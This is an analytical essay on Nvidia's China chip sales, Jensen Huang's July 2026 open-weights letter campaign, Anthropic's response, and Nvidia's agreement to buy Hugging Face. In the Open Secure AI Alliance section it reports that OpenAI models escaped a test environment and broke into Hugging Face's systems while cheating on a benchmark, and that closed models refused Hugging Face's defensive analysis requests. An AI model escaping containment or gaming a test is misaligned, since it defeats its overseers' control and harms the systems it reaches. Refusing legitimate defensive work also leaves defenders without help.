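The US government began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and Nvidia designed a weaker Hopper chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a license to export the H20 too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments, and expected to lose another $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter, according to Phillips in *Nvidia*.

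| Period | What changed | Nvidia's licensed sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Washington licensed some H20 sales to certain customers | About $60 million by the annual filing |
| January and February 2026 | Washington began reviewing applications for the more powerful H200 case by case, then licensed small amounts | None by the annual filing |
| August to October 2026 | Nvidia shipped licensed Hopper products | $2.4 billion |
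| November 2026 | Nvidia stopped shipping them | None planned |

The $60 million was about 0.03% of fiscal 2026 revenue, and the H20 charge was 75 times as large. Nvidia's forecast of about $78 billion for the quarter to April 2026 assumed no data center computing revenue from China.

The $2.4 billion was a real change, but it made up only 2% of the $115.8 billion Nvidia took in that quarter. Colette Kress, who was briefly interim chief executive, announced the halt without explaining it, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 again assumes no such revenue from China, as secwatch.observer noted.

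By then Chinese restrictions were as much of an obstacle as American ones. The U.S. government had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, not yet cleared to enter the mainland. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, that stock would be worth $15 billion, or six times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter.

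### The chips behind the Chinese models

A developer can train a model on one company's chips and serve it on another's, and anyone who downloads the weights can run it on a third company's. The training hardware is clearest for the older Chinese models. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, lists 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs, a less capable version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China before the US government barred its export there in 2023. Moonshot AI also reported using H800s to train Kimi K2, the predecessor of Kimi K3.

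The evidence on the newer models is much weaker. In July 2026, according to Axios, the White House's top science official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology and said it had "likely" used Nvidia chips to build its Kimi model. The claim about the chips remains an allegation, and it doesn't establish whether Moonshot bought them legally, rented them abroad or obtained them some other way. It is also not well established which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. A version tuned for Huawei's chips would show that DeepSeek wanted V4 to run well on them, but not that it had trained the model on them.

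At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If the reports are right, Nvidia already earns money from Chinese developers through sales it records elsewhere, so its licensed sales to China understate how much it depends on those developers. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. He also said that no company could stop smuggling alone.

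When a U.S. company pays a hosting firm to run a Chinese model on Nvidia GPUs, it adds to demand for Nvidia chips, even if the developer trained the model on Huawei chips.

### Huang's case for keeping Chinese developers

Huang set out his argument in his April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that half of the world's AI developers are in China and that the country contributes more open models than any other. Developers tune their models for the chips they have, so if Chinese developers have Huawei chips, their models will work best on Huawei systems. A company in India or the Middle East that downloads one of these models may well buy Huawei systems to run it. Nvidia would then lose customers far outside China because of export controls. "The day that DeepSeek comes out on Huawei first", Huang said, would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States.

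The argument depends on the models being open. If a Chinese developer tuned a closed model for Huawei's chips, the choice would mainly affect that developer's own data centers. Anyone can build a data center around an open-weight model, so the same choice could influence chip purchases in many countries.

Patel doubted that customers would be tied to Huawei in this way. He said an open model can run on any maker's chips and that Anthropic already runs its models on three kinds of chip. Huang replied that switching takes a lot of work and that customers in poorer countries want a model to run well out of the box. Switching does take a single customer a lot of work, but with open weights only one team has to do it. Nvidia's engineers could tune a popular model for its GPUs and share the result with everyone. When Patel suggested this, Huang objected that "AI is more than kernel optimization",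 then added, "We're going to do our best."

They would have more trouble with the model's basic design. A model designed around Huawei's chips might run as poorly on Nvidia's as DeepSeek's design, which was built around Nvidia's Hopper chips, does on Google's TPUs. This possibility is probably the best support for Huang's fear.

Patel also questioned whether Huawei could export competitive chips. Its 910C has a third to half of the H200's performance on the usual measures, he said, and export controls on chipmaking equipment keep Chinese factories on an older manufacturing process. Huang answered that Huawei can connect more chips and that China has plenty of electricity to run them. He added that better transistors explain little of Nvidia's progress. By his account, transistors improved by about 75% between Hopper and Blackwell, while the whole system became 50 times better. His point about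 electricity works for data centers in China but is much less convincing for foreign buyers, who would have to pay for the extra power.

Patel then said that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China without locking anyone in. Huang said that computing platforms are much harder to replace than cars, and cited x86 and Arm, the two main families of ordinary processors. His answer is fair but incomplete, because Beijing itself is now limiting imports of Nvidia's chips, and a government willing to pay for a change of platform can override its developers' reluctance.

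### What the sales might cost

Opponents of the sales worry more about what Chinese labs would do with the chips. Patel cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Anthropic held it back so that American companies could fix them first. Patel also cited estimates that China can produce only a tenth as much computing power as the United States. He argued that with more computing power, a Chinese lab might have built a model that capable sooner and run far more copies of it. Huang said that China already had enough computing power for such a model, and recommended that researchers from the two countries discuss what AI should not be used for.

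Patel then asked how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to beat Huawei's yet make no difference to what Chinese labs achieve. Huang replied that without a better choice, "you'll take the only choice you have". This explains Huawei's record sales well enough, but it also supports much of Patel's point. If Chinese labs want Nvidia's chips because they are better, selling to those labs makes them stronger. Huang eventually said, "of course we're going to send them compute", and argued that the benefits to the American chip industry were worth it.

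He may be right about that, but his commercial interest makes him a poor judge of it. He complained to Patel that export controls made one layer of the AI industry, the one Nvidia is in, lose a whole market to benefit another. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, called him an unreliable narrator promoting his company's interests. Brown, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race*, quoted a critic who did not blame Huang for wanting the sales but would not go to him for "objective advice" about China.

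Some supporters of export controls also have a commercial interest in them. Dario Amodei supports the controls, and his company, Anthropic, would gain if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips. Such an interest is harder to attribute to David Feith, a former official at the State Department and the National Security Council. In his June 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026) called export controls important for preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages.

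### Whether Huang defended Chinese models to regain China

In July 2026 Huang called models like Kimi "excellent" and opposed banning them, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. A critic could easily see this as an attempt to please Beijing or to soften Washington's attitude to China in general. GamesBeat noted in its report on the letter, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI*, that Huang wants to sell China the most advanced chips.

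Huang had also linked chip sales in China to open models himself. On an earnings call in 2025, soon after the H20 rule, he said that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Phillips quoted him telling investors that "America wins" when models such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen run best on American infrastructure. In October 2025 he warned that policies meant to hurt China can hurt the United States more, according to Ma (2025).

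Nvidia could probably gain more from sales in China than it would lose if Americans stopped using Chinese models. If it won half of a $50 billion Chinese market, it would gain $25 billion a year, before allowing for the 25% tariff that Washington charges on H200s bound for China. At the time of the letter, Nvidia's data center revenue was running at about $356 billion a year. If Americans running Chinese models accounted for 2% of that, and a ban caused half of their work to disappear or move to other makers' chips, Nvidia would lose about $3.6 billion a year. The 2% and the half are both guesses, and the loss would be smaller while Nvidia is short of supply, because other customers would take the chips.

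On these figures, China is worth about seven times as much to Nvidia as the American use it would lose under a ban. Protecting the American business would therefore have been Huang's stronger reason for the campaign only if it was at least seven times as likely to prevent a ban as to reopen China. With China sales at their August to October 2026 rate, or $9.6 billion a year, the ratio falls below three.

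Even the higher ratio seems plausible. In the letter, Huang directly asked Washington not to restrict open models and didn't mention export controls. Washington had already licensed some H200 sales, and no American policy on open models could make Beijing let the chips in. Huang's praise for Chinese models might have earned him some goodwill in Beijing, but the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong suggest it didn't achieve much.

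The praise could also have hurt his case for selling more advanced chips. If Moonshot did build Kimi on Nvidia hardware, the better the model, the stronger the argument for cutting off the supply. Huang could answer that Kimi shows the controls have failed, which is close to what he told Patel. But senators who believed the White House's allegation would more likely conclude that the controls needed tightening. Defending Kimi in public that week would have been a considerable risk if Huang's only aim had been to regain sales in China.

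## July 2026: Kimi K3, threatened restrictions and Huang's campaign

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on Thursday 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. In coding tests by Arena, a company that evaluates AI models, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also finished above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

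Washington spent the next week debating Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose weights Moonshot had not yet released. Huang shared the open letter on Friday 24 July, the last working day before the weights were due.

### From the release to the sanctions threat

Chip stocks fell on Friday 17 July. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, was down 3.9% that morning. In *US stocks plunge as concerns of ‘DeepSeek 2.0’ hit chipmakers*, Leon and Stamm blamed Moonshot's announcement. The index recovered to close down 1.6%. Nvidia fell 2.2%, compared with 17% on the day of the DeepSeek sell-off.

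K3 was one of several causes. In *Chip stock pullback sparks worries about AI rally strength, leveraged trades*, Cherian, Ahmed and Krauskopf also pointed to profit-taking, heavy borrowing by investors, and a report that Google's next flagship model was months late. The index lost about 10% in the week of K3's release and ended it just over 20% below its late-June high, so more than half of the decline came before that week.

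On the same Friday, Chinese president Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, saw this as a problem for American supporters of open models, because Xi was now making much the same case against restrictions as they were. That overlap may help explain why the signatories wrote so much about American leadership and nothing about China.

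On Tuesday 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the administration was examining Chinese models for stolen American intellectual property and could impose sanctions. According to Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the letter, Bessent had also raised the possibility of adding developers to the Entity List, a U.S. trade blacklist, and requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the White House had also reportedly considered making those companies guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches.

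On Wednesday, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He said the company had built a platform that switched between "multiple methods of access to avoid detection", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. He also said Moonshot had acquired restricted servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Thailand, Quartz (2026) reported. China's commerce ministry rejected the distillation accusation and said developers in both countries commonly use the technique, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

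These measures concerned Chinese models and the American companies that use them. None would have stopped an American company from publishing its own weights. The signatories defended open weights in general, which were easier to argue for in Washington than the right to use Kimi K3.

### What Huang told Axios

A few hours after Bessent's remarks on 21 July, Huang gave Axios an interview at a plant in Fort Worth, Texas, where the Taiwanese company Wistron makes AI equipment for Nvidia. He said great AI leads to more use, even if it is open and wherever it comes from. "Whenever there's more use, you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers", he added, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

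Huang gave this commercial benefit as a reason to let American companies use Chinese models. He presumably saw no conflict between Nvidia's interests and the country's, since he also expected more data centers, more services and wider use of AI across industries. One can accept his forecast for Nvidia and still doubt that the two interests align so closely.

He also said that Wall Street had "misunderstood the impact of Kimi again this time", as it had with DeepSeek. Some investors may have, but the claim overstates K3's role in the sell-off. Chip stocks were still up more than 60% for the year, and someone who sold to lock in a profit or repay a loan hadn't misunderstood Kimi. Worrying about K3's efficiency was also reasonable, as it had been with R1.

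Huang told Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic had no reason to fear open models. In his view, free models introduce more people to AI, and many of them will later pay for a closed service that is more convenient, reliable or capable. Nagle and Yue's finding that many customers stay with closed models partly supports this. But K3 was closer to the frontier than the models they studied, and its price might lead more customers to switch.

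He said it was a "misconception" that downloaded Chinese models give Beijing a backdoor, because a company can run a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model can reach. A sandbox is a good defense against a model that sends data to its developer, but it is less useful against one trained to write subtly insecure code, because the flaws remain when the code is used outside the sandbox.

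Huang also said Anthropic should offer Claude Mythos, a closed model with restricted access, to "everyone". "Let Anthropic run", he said. Anthropic mostly uses Google's and Amazon's chips, so Nvidia would probably gain less from wider use of Mythos than from wider use of K3. He seems to have objected to limits on AI use in general, whether the model was open or closed.

### Who organized the letter

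Several outlets treated Huang as the letter's leader. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) called it "Huang's letter", and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described it as "led by" him. He probably did less to organize it than these descriptions suggest.

Microsoft published the letter on its own website, kept the list of signatories and handled enquiries. Once the list had passed 270 names, Microsoft announced that it was closed to new ones. Nadella promoted the letter hours before Huang did, according to the news site State of AI. Huxiu named Microsoft as the lead and said that the companies behind the letter had been preparing their position for nearly two years. If that is right, K3 influenced the letter's timing more than its content. None of these accounts identifies who drafted the letter.

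The letter's wording offers some clues. Fortune (2026) reported that in the week of K3's release, Nadella complained in a blog post that companies using closed models were "paying twice", once for tokens and again by handing over the knowledge that makes the models useful. The signatories similarly wrote that organizations don't want to "lose the knowledge and capabilities they build over time". Axios reported no such complaint from Huang. The prediction of more competition among cloud chips also suits Microsoft, which buys Nvidia's chips and designs its own.

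Other passages sound more like Huang. He had warned Axios about relying on "one single source of failure", and the signatories warned of "single points of failure". He had said that governments should punish companies for breaking contracts or violating privacy, not for distillation itself, and the letter has a similar passage. Nvidia also reused the phrase "That future is worth building" in its own statement on 27 July. Its staff may have helped write the letter or simply borrowed from a text they had just signed. Microsoft most likely organized the letter and took suggestions from Nvidia, while Huang became the letter's best-known promoter.

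His post drew attention partly because he had run Nvidia for more than three decades without using X. It had over 11 million views by that afternoon, and Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, wrote that Huang had "fronted" the letter. Nadella shared the same document from an established account and got much less credit. Huang therefore seemed to lead the effort partly because the post was his first, although he must have known it would attract notice.

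The letter's signatories wrote about American leadership and sovereignty, while Huang wrote in the message he attached that AI would "be built by every country" and that open models "enable sovereignty". Nvidia sells a lot of hardware for national computing projects, so he had foreign customers to think about as well as officials in Washington.

### Huang's shares and his position in Washington

Huang has a large personal stake in Nvidia. His loss in the DeepSeek sell-off was about 3.4% of the fall in Nvidia's market value, which implies that he owned roughly that share of the company. With that stake, a 1% rise in Nvidia's share price adds about $340 million to his wealth for every $1 trillion the company is worth. Almost any chief executive's annual pay would be small compared with such a gain, though his holding may have changed since the sell-off.

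Huang's shares strengthen the commercial explanation, but they don't explain why he would choose open weights as a cause, because he gains from anything that raises Nvidia's value, including sales to closed labs. They do give him a reason to care about the share price in a bad week.

Huang was taking sides in an argument within the administration. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Kratsios wanted action against Chinese developers, but Huang had a prominent White House adviser on his side in David Sacks, who had publicly championed open-weight AI. Sacks was no longer AI czar, but he co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and kept his influence, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He had used K3's success to argue against regulating American AI, saying, "This is how you lose the AI race".

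Huang was nevertheless putting Nvidia's export licenses at some risk, since Kratsios made his accusation about restricted Nvidia hardware a day after Huang praised K3. Forlini noted that by 28 July, authorities in Taiwan had also detained an Nvidia employee suspected of helping to export restricted servers illegally.

### What each passage would do for Nvidia

| Passage in the letter | Who else would gain | Likely effect on Nvidia |
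|---|---|---|
| More computing for startups and researchers | Cloud companies, startups, other chipmakers | Favorable, since much of the money would buy Nvidia hardware |
| Investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluations | Universities and developers of open models | Favorable, since others would share costs that Nvidia now bears for Nemotron |
| No premature restrictions on open models | Hosting firms and companies seeking cheaper AI | Favorable if use grows and stays on Nvidia chips |
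| Protection for legitimate distillation | Developers of smaller models | Mildly favorable, though some closed labs that buy its chips may object |
| Stronger application layers | Software companies such as Microsoft and ServiceNow | Indirectly favorable through higher use |
| Freedom to run models wherever a business needs | Most customers | Mixed, since customers could also choose other chips |
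| Smaller, efficient models for routine tasks | Most customers | Mixed, since each task may need less hardware |
| More rivalry across "cloud chips" | AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon | Unfavorable |

The requests to government generally suit Nvidia, and most of the passages less favorable to it are predictions or descriptions that require nothing of the company. The signatories didn't propose, for example, that the government fund software to help developers switch between chips from different makers.

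The support for smaller models is harder to dismiss as self-interest, because customers who followed that advice could buy less hardware unless lower prices led to much more use. If Huang believed his own argument, he expected that increase in use, so even this passage is consistent with the commercial explanation.

### The signatories

Nvidia was the only one of the first 25 signatories whose main business is processors. Five signed mainly as developers of open models: Meta, Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI and Black Forest Labs. Seven, including Palantir, Replit and ServiceNow, were software companies that use AI in their products. The rest included investors, open-source organizations and large suppliers such as Dell and IBM.

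The list of signatories overstates how many independent interests were involved. Huxiu pointed out that the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator signed alongside the American Innovators Network, a lobby group they had set up in 2025. Several signatories also had ties to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together* lists Black Forest Labs and Mistral as founding members of that coalition, and Huang had named Reflection and CrowdStrike in his letter to shareholders two months earlier.

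The list grew to 77 names by about 27 July, according to the trade site PPC Land, and Willison counted 235 on 2 August. Commercial interest could easily explain why most of the later signatories that Microsoft lists signed. CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius rent out computing; Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI host open models; and Lenovo and Hewlett Packard Enterprise sell servers. Companies such as Uber, DoorDash and Spotify could save money by using cheaper models.

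AMD and Intel also fit the commercial explanation, but their signatures support an industry-wide motive more than one specific to Nvidia. Both would benefit if free models increased total demand for processors. AMD would gain even more if open weights also helped it take customers and market share from Nvidia.

The decisions by Google, Amazon and OpenAI to sign are harder to explain. Google and OpenAI earn money from closed models, and on the day of the letter Constantin named them and Anthropic as the companies with the most to gain from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Amazon also signed, despite being Anthropic's largest investor, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026).

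Amazon is the easiest of these to explain, because its cloud can host open models and run them on its own Trainium chips. Google also has a cloud and its own chips. OpenAI sells neither, and price competition from K3 could hurt it badly. Forlini suggested that OpenAI feared government control over which models companies may offer, after having to work "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing".

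A simpler explanation is that OpenAI and Google risked very little by signing. The letter didn't commit them to publish anything, and refusing would have invited the criticism that Anthropic was already getting. Their signatures count against the idea that companies always take the position that suits their main product, but they are little help in explaining Nvidia, whose position does suit its main product.

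### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei responded on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that such models are "a public good" when they lack dangerous capabilities.

Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and a model trained in secret for China's army might be the most dangerous of all. He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks. Open weights may increase that risk, because developers can't easily monitor or restrict the models and can't withdraw them. But he thinks banning American businesses from using them would achieve little, since the attackers are unlikely to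 be legitimate businesses.

He proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against "industrial-scale distillation", and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. The chip proposal threatens Nvidia more directly than anything he wrote about open weights. He and Huang agreed that Washington shouldn't ban Chinese open models but disagreed sharply about whether Nvidia should sell China the hardware to make them.

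Amodei accepted much of the letter, including its claims that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He rejected the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defense would take years even if everything went well.

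The signatories had argued mainly from cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes find and repair a flaw within hours. Nobody can repair a population's immune systems that quickly, so Amodei's objection is strong on biological attacks, where the letter is weakest. It doesn't show that today's open models can help much with such an attack. He wanted tests before release to answer that question, which is more careful than assuming that openness favors either attackers or defenders.

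Mandatory tests could still restrict open models in practice. If a closed model gives dangerous answers about viruses, its developer can filter requests, monitor for misuse and submit it for testing again. An open model's developer can add similar protections, but users can remove them after downloading the model. A test that took this into account would block open models more often. Amodei mentioned research on safer ways to train open models, so he didn't treat the problem as hopeless, but a developer of frontier open models could reasonably see his proposal as a serious obstacle.

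Anthropic has commercial interests too. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to go public while charging premium prices for closed models, according to Axios. Chip controls would slow its Chinese rivals, and limits on distillation would protect its models from copying. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Amodei admitted that a ban would shield American labs from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

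His opposition to the ban is some evidence for that, since a ban would have been the most direct protection available. A day later, he signed a petition asking the U.S. government to help develop tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. A slowdown could hurt Anthropic's growth, though it might also preserve its lead. His motives are about as hard to separate as Huang's, because both men sincerely defend policies that would benefit their companies.

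### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On the day of Amodei's reply, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that plan to share open tools for cybersecurity. The alliance is much better evidence of Huang's leadership than the letter, because Nvidia announced it, recruited partners and contributed its own software. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* counted more than 35 founding partners. Nvidia probably began recruiting them before the letter appeared.

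The alliance's projects cover the whole AI agent, including the harness, the software that connects a model to tools and controls what it can do. Nvidia contributed models, data and NOOA, a research framework for making agents easier to test and trace. Microsoft contributed a system in which several agents look for software flaws and debate whether each flaw is real. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia asked policymakers to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

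Nvidia's main example was an attack earlier that month. OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios. Closed models refused Hugging Face's requests to analyze the attack because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

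This is a good example of a defender who needed an open model, and a rule against Chinese models might have prevented the company from using that one. It is less persuasive as an argument for open weights in every case, because closed labs could give verified security teams access to models that don't refuse such work, although a company under attack may not have time to apply. The incident also can't show how often attackers benefit from the same freedom.

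OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent at the launch. Nvidia's list of partners later grew to more than 100, including Amazon and Intel, but still did not include those three or AMD. Joining Nvidia's alliance required more than signing Microsoft's letter, and companies' decisions about joining matched their business interests more closely than their decisions about signing. OpenAI and Google may also have stayed out for other reasons, such as their own security projects.

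### Other explanations for the campaign

Huang may have wanted to reassure investors. His comments to Axios about Wall Street support this, and his own wealth gave him a reason to do so. But the interview served that purpose much better than the letter, whose signatories promised customers cheaper AI. That promise would do little to reassure investors who feared that cheap models would make data centers unprofitable.

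The campaign didn't noticeably calm the market either. On 28 July, the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, closed 9.5% below its June record, according to Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026). The next day, the memory-chip maker SK Hynix reported a sixfold rise in quarterly profit, and its shares fell 19%. Huang may still have intended the campaign to reassure investors, but Nvidia was due to report its results in August, and strong sales figures would have been more convincing than a letter about policy.

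Fear of wider regulation better explains the coalition as a whole, since even companies that didn't like Kimi K3 could worry about which models officials might restrict next. In June, the administration had imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for nearly three weeks. By late July, it was finishing a framework for developers to submit advanced models to the government before release. Michele Catasta of Replit told Forlini that banning Chinese open models would "create an awful precedent".

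After the H20 rule, Nvidia had more experience of sudden restrictions than most signatories. But its fear of new restrictions is hard to separate from its commercial interest, because if officials limit which models people may use, people will probably use less AI and need fewer chips. Concern about regulation explains why Huang acted in July, but chip sales are still one of the main reasons he would care about regulation.

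Huang may also have meant what he wrote. Nvidia had been publishing open models since 2023 and formed the Nemotron Coalition four months before K3 appeared. Huang had called R1 good for the whole industry in January 2026, when no ban was under discussion. He is therefore unlikely to have invented his views in response to bad news in July. But Nvidia already expected to profit from open models when it made these commitments, so they don't prove that his views were independent of the company's business.

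Huang's earlier remarks also suggest that openness was never his main principle. "Proprietary versus open is not a thing", he said at Nvidia's GTC conference, according to a post by Nvidia's Kari Briski that the site TrustMeBro reposted. He wanted people to use both kinds of model, and in a single interview in July he defended Kimi K3 and asked for the release of Mythos.

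## August to December 2026: Nvidia's results and its agreement to buy Hugging Face

Nvidia's sales kept growing quickly after the letter. Revenue rose from $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026 to $115.8 billion in the next quarter, and data center revenue rose from $89.0 billion to $107.6 billion. In August, Nvidia had forecast revenue of $108 billion for the later quarter, plus or minus 2%, assuming no data center computing revenue from China (NVIDIA, 2026). Actual revenue was $7.8 billion above the midpoint of that forecast.

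The letter can hardly have affected these figures. The earlier quarter ended two days after Huang's post, and large customers usually order Nvidia's systems months ahead, so they had probably ordered much of what it shipped in the later quarter before Kimi K3 appeared. But the results are evidence against the fear that K3 would quickly lead cloud companies and closed labs to cancel their orders.

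Nvidia expected its growth to continue. It forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027, 12% more than in the previous quarter, but the forecast quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the following fiscal year from 70% to 75%. Nvidia's supply commitments also grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Those commitments are better evidence of what Nvidia expects than its executives' statements, because it would lose heavily on them if demand fell.

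### The customer split

Nvidia divides its data center sales between hyperscalers and a group it calls "AI clouds, industrial and enterprise," which covers smaller AI clouds, national computing projects, ordinary companies and data centers cut off from outside networks. In the October quarter, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion and the second group for $47.5 billion, up 195% in a year, according to secwatch.observer's automated summary of Nvidia's filing. The summary could contain mistakes, but the two figures add up to the total Nvidia reported and are in line with the July split in Fortune (2026).

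| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers | AI clouds, industrial and enterprise | Second group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about $35 billion | about $16 billion | 31% |
| April 2026 | about $43 billion | about $32 billion | 43% |
| July 2026 | $49 billion | $40 billion | 45% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% |

The October 2025 and April 2026 figures are approximate, because they come from working backward from published growth rates.

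Customers other than hyperscalers accounted for about $31 billion of the $56 billion increase in data center sales over the year. This broadened Nvidia's customer base, which fits Huang's interest in having many independent buyers, but most of the shift came before his letter. In the first full quarter after the letter, sales to hyperscalers grew by about 23% and sales to everyone else by about 19%. That left the other customers with 44% of data center sales, a little less than the half Colette Kress had described in August. One quarter is too short to establish a trend.

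The split is much less informative about open models. A government or hospital system that runs an open-weight model on its own servers would appear in the second group, and so would an AI cloud that rents GPUs to a firm hosting Kimi K3. But AI clouds also rent to closed labs, and hyperscalers host many open models. During the October quarter, Nvidia expanded Anthropic's access to its Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems "through cloud providers", according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Those chips could fall into either group, depending on the provider.

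The 195% increase in the second group's spending is consistent with either large or small growth in spending on open models. Suppose, using invented shares, that open models accounted for a quarter of the group's spending in October 2025, or about $4 billion. If their share was still a quarter a year later, spending on them had risen to about $12 billion. If their share had fallen to 10% because closed labs rented so much of the new capacity, it had risen to only $4.75 billion.

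Nvidia could settle the matter by publishing its own estimate of how much demand comes from open models. Huang named them as a source of demand in the August results, but the announcement gave no figure. Blackwood (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia doesn't even report sales for training and inference separately.

Nvidia's desktop hardware business is much smaller but more closely tied to open weights. Someone who wants to run a language model on a desktop computer needs one that can be downloaded, which rules out nearly all of the closed labs' best models. In the July quarter, Nvidia launched a program to make popular open models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and Nemotron, run faster on its desktop hardware. Nvidia was therefore already tuning Chinese models for its own chips, the remedy that Dwarkesh Patel had suggested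 to Huang in April. Edge computing, the segment that includes desktop hardware as well as cars and robots, brought in $8.2 billion in the October quarter, up 42% from a year earlier but only 7% of Nvidia's revenue.

Huang's campaign doesn't seem to have lost Nvidia any business with Anthropic, the main lab on the other side. Nvidia gave Anthropic more capacity and continued to work with the lab's engineers on adapting future chips to Claude.

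### The agreement

On 3 September, Huang announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that Nvidia would buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, for $12,930,300,000. The figure is presumably a joke, since 129303 is the Unicode number of the hugging-face emoji, the company's logo. The companies had signed the agreement a day earlier. The price consists of about $11.9 billion for the business and up to $1.0 billion in shares for employees who stay, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators allow it, so Hugging Face was still independent in early December.

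Only Nvidia's roughly $20 billion deal with the chip startup Groq in December 2025 was larger. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its leading staff without buying the company.

Fortune (2026) wrote in late August, when the deal was still under discussion, that Hugging Face had once turned down $500 million from Nvidia, reportedly because it did not want a single dominant investor. By Huang's account, Hugging Face's co-founder and chief executive, Clem Delangue, approached him while considering what the company should do next and thought Nvidia would be a good owner. Huang said Nvidia could make the site safer and more reliable, and improve its tools for evaluating and running models. These are sensible reasons for Hugging Face to want a rich owner, but they don't explain why that owner should be a chip company.

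In the same announcement, Huang wrote that he had "coauthored" the July letter. His July post had introduced it only as a letter that Nvidia had signed. He may have had a larger part in writing it than that post suggested, but he also had a reason to emphasize his role in September, when he was trying to persuade 18 million wary developers that Nvidia believed in openness.

### What Nvidia would gain

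Developers use Hugging Face to share more than three million models and 500,000 datasets, by Huang's count, and more than 200,000 companies use it to find, adapt and run AI. Fortune (2026) described this reach as a key part of what Nvidia was paying for. Nvidia counts 7.5 million developers of its own. Many of them must also use Hugging Face, but the site also reaches many people who have never installed CUDA and may not know which chip runs their model.

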